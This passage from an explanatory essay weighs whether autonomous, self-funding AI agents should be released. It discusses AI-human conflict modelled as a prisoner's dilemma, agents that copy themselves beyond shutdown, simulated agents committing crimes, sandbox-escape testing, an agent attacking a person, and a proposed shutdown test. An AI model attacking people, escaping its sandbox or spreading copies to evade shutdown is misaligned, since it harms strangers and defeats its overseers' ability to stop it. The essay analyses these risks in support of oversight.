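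**Economic rights could prevent conflict.** In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider future AI systems that can make long-term plans and whose goals conflict with ours. They argue that people and such systems would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. A promise not to mistreat AI systems would do little to change this. But if AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, both sides could profit from many small trades, and an attack would end those profits.

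A simplified version of the reasoning shows when this would work. Let g be what one side gains from trade each year, δ the chance that trade continues for another year, and W the one-time gain from a successful attack. Peace pays better when

g / (1 − δ) > W

If trade is worth 3 units a year and an attack is worth 20, the discount factor δ has to be above 0.85 for trading to be worth more than attacking. If AI systems come to need people less and the value of trade falls to 1 unit a year, δ has to be above 0.95. Salib and Goldstein recognise that rights have limits as a safety measure. Trade does least to keep the peace when one side has little to offer.

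Their argument is a serious reason not to treat every capable AI system as an enemy, but a much weaker reason to release an Automaton now. This is because today's market-research agents aren't weighing trade against war, and a trading partner that can move its money and copy itself before a court acts is hard to hold to a contract. Governments could grant economic rights to registered systems that remain under some control, whether or not they were legal persons.

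Trade also carries a risk of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI systems take over more of what they do. COAI Research's *Position* connects the Automaton with this risk. Even without an attack, people could slowly lose control of the economy while each sale benefited both sides.

### Disagreement over reliability

Part of the dispute is about facts. If agents almost never caused serious harm, fewer people would object to leaving them alone.

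Fortune (2026) reported on simulated societies of unsupervised agents, whose outcomes differed greatly by model. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 simulated crimes in 15 days. Those on GPT-5-mini committed only two, but neglected their own survival, so their simulation lasted seven days. Agents running on Claude cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, which was peaceful but made it unlikely that anyone would catch a bad idea.

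Newer models have since replaced these, and the crimes were simulated, so the counts don't provide a failure rate for today's agents. They do suggest that changing the model can greatly change an agent's behaviour. The Automaton changes its own model whenever its money runs low, so tests of the expensive model might not predict how the agent behaves then.

Supporters of release can reasonably expect reliability to improve. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests of whether a model would try to cross its sandbox's boundary. But better models are also better at earning money and keeping servers running. The agent that earned nothing in 14 days was unlikely to keep running without its sponsor's support. Releasing a version that could find paying customers would require much stronger evidence that it respects limits, since running out of money would no longer stop it.

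### Disagreement over who bears the risk

Suppose everyone agrees that an agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of seriously harming a stranger. Its operator may think the risk is worth taking. If 10,000 people each release such an agent, about ten strangers a year will be seriously harmed, and none of them agreed to the risk. More testing could make the estimate more precise, but it can't settle whether the operators have the right to impose the risk.

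Supporters of release can answer that people put each other at risk all the time. Drivers don't ask every pedestrian for permission, and a society that required everyone's consent would ban most useful technology. That's true, but drivers need licences and usually insurance, and after an accident there is normally somebody to question and sue. The comparison supports releasing agents that have an identifiable operator and some way to pay victims, but it is weaker for agents that have neither.

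Mitchell and colleagues' first premise also needs to be broader here, because it concerns how much control a *user* gives up. Scott Shambaugh never had any control over the agent that attacked him. Even if an operator knowingly accepts every risk, that acceptance covers only the operator's own losses.

### Disagreement over whether a release can be reversed

People who agree about both the odds and the rights may still disagree about whether anyone can undo a release. Suppose an agent would bring $1 million in benefits and has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If its operator can stop it within a day, the damage might reach $2 million, so the expected loss is $100,000 and release looks worthwhile. If nobody can stop it and the damage reaches $100 million, the expected loss is $5 million, five times the benefit.

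People who trust hosts and model companies to cut off a bad agent will tend to see release as an experiment, while those who expect agents to spread across many hosts, running models that anyone can download, will see it as irreversible. Both could be right about different agents. In February, Wen could have stopped paying for the automatons that ran on his credits, but he couldn't recall copies of the code from other people's machines.

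Before release, an operator can partly test whether an agent can be shut down. In a closed environment, the operator lets the agent start copies of itself, then has someone else try to shut everything down without the agent's cooperation. If anything is still running a day later, the operator can't honestly promise to end the experiment if it goes wrong.

An agent that fails this test shouldn't be on the open internet. Its operator would be exposing strangers to a risk that nobody can remove, for benefits that an agent with a working off switch could almost always provide.
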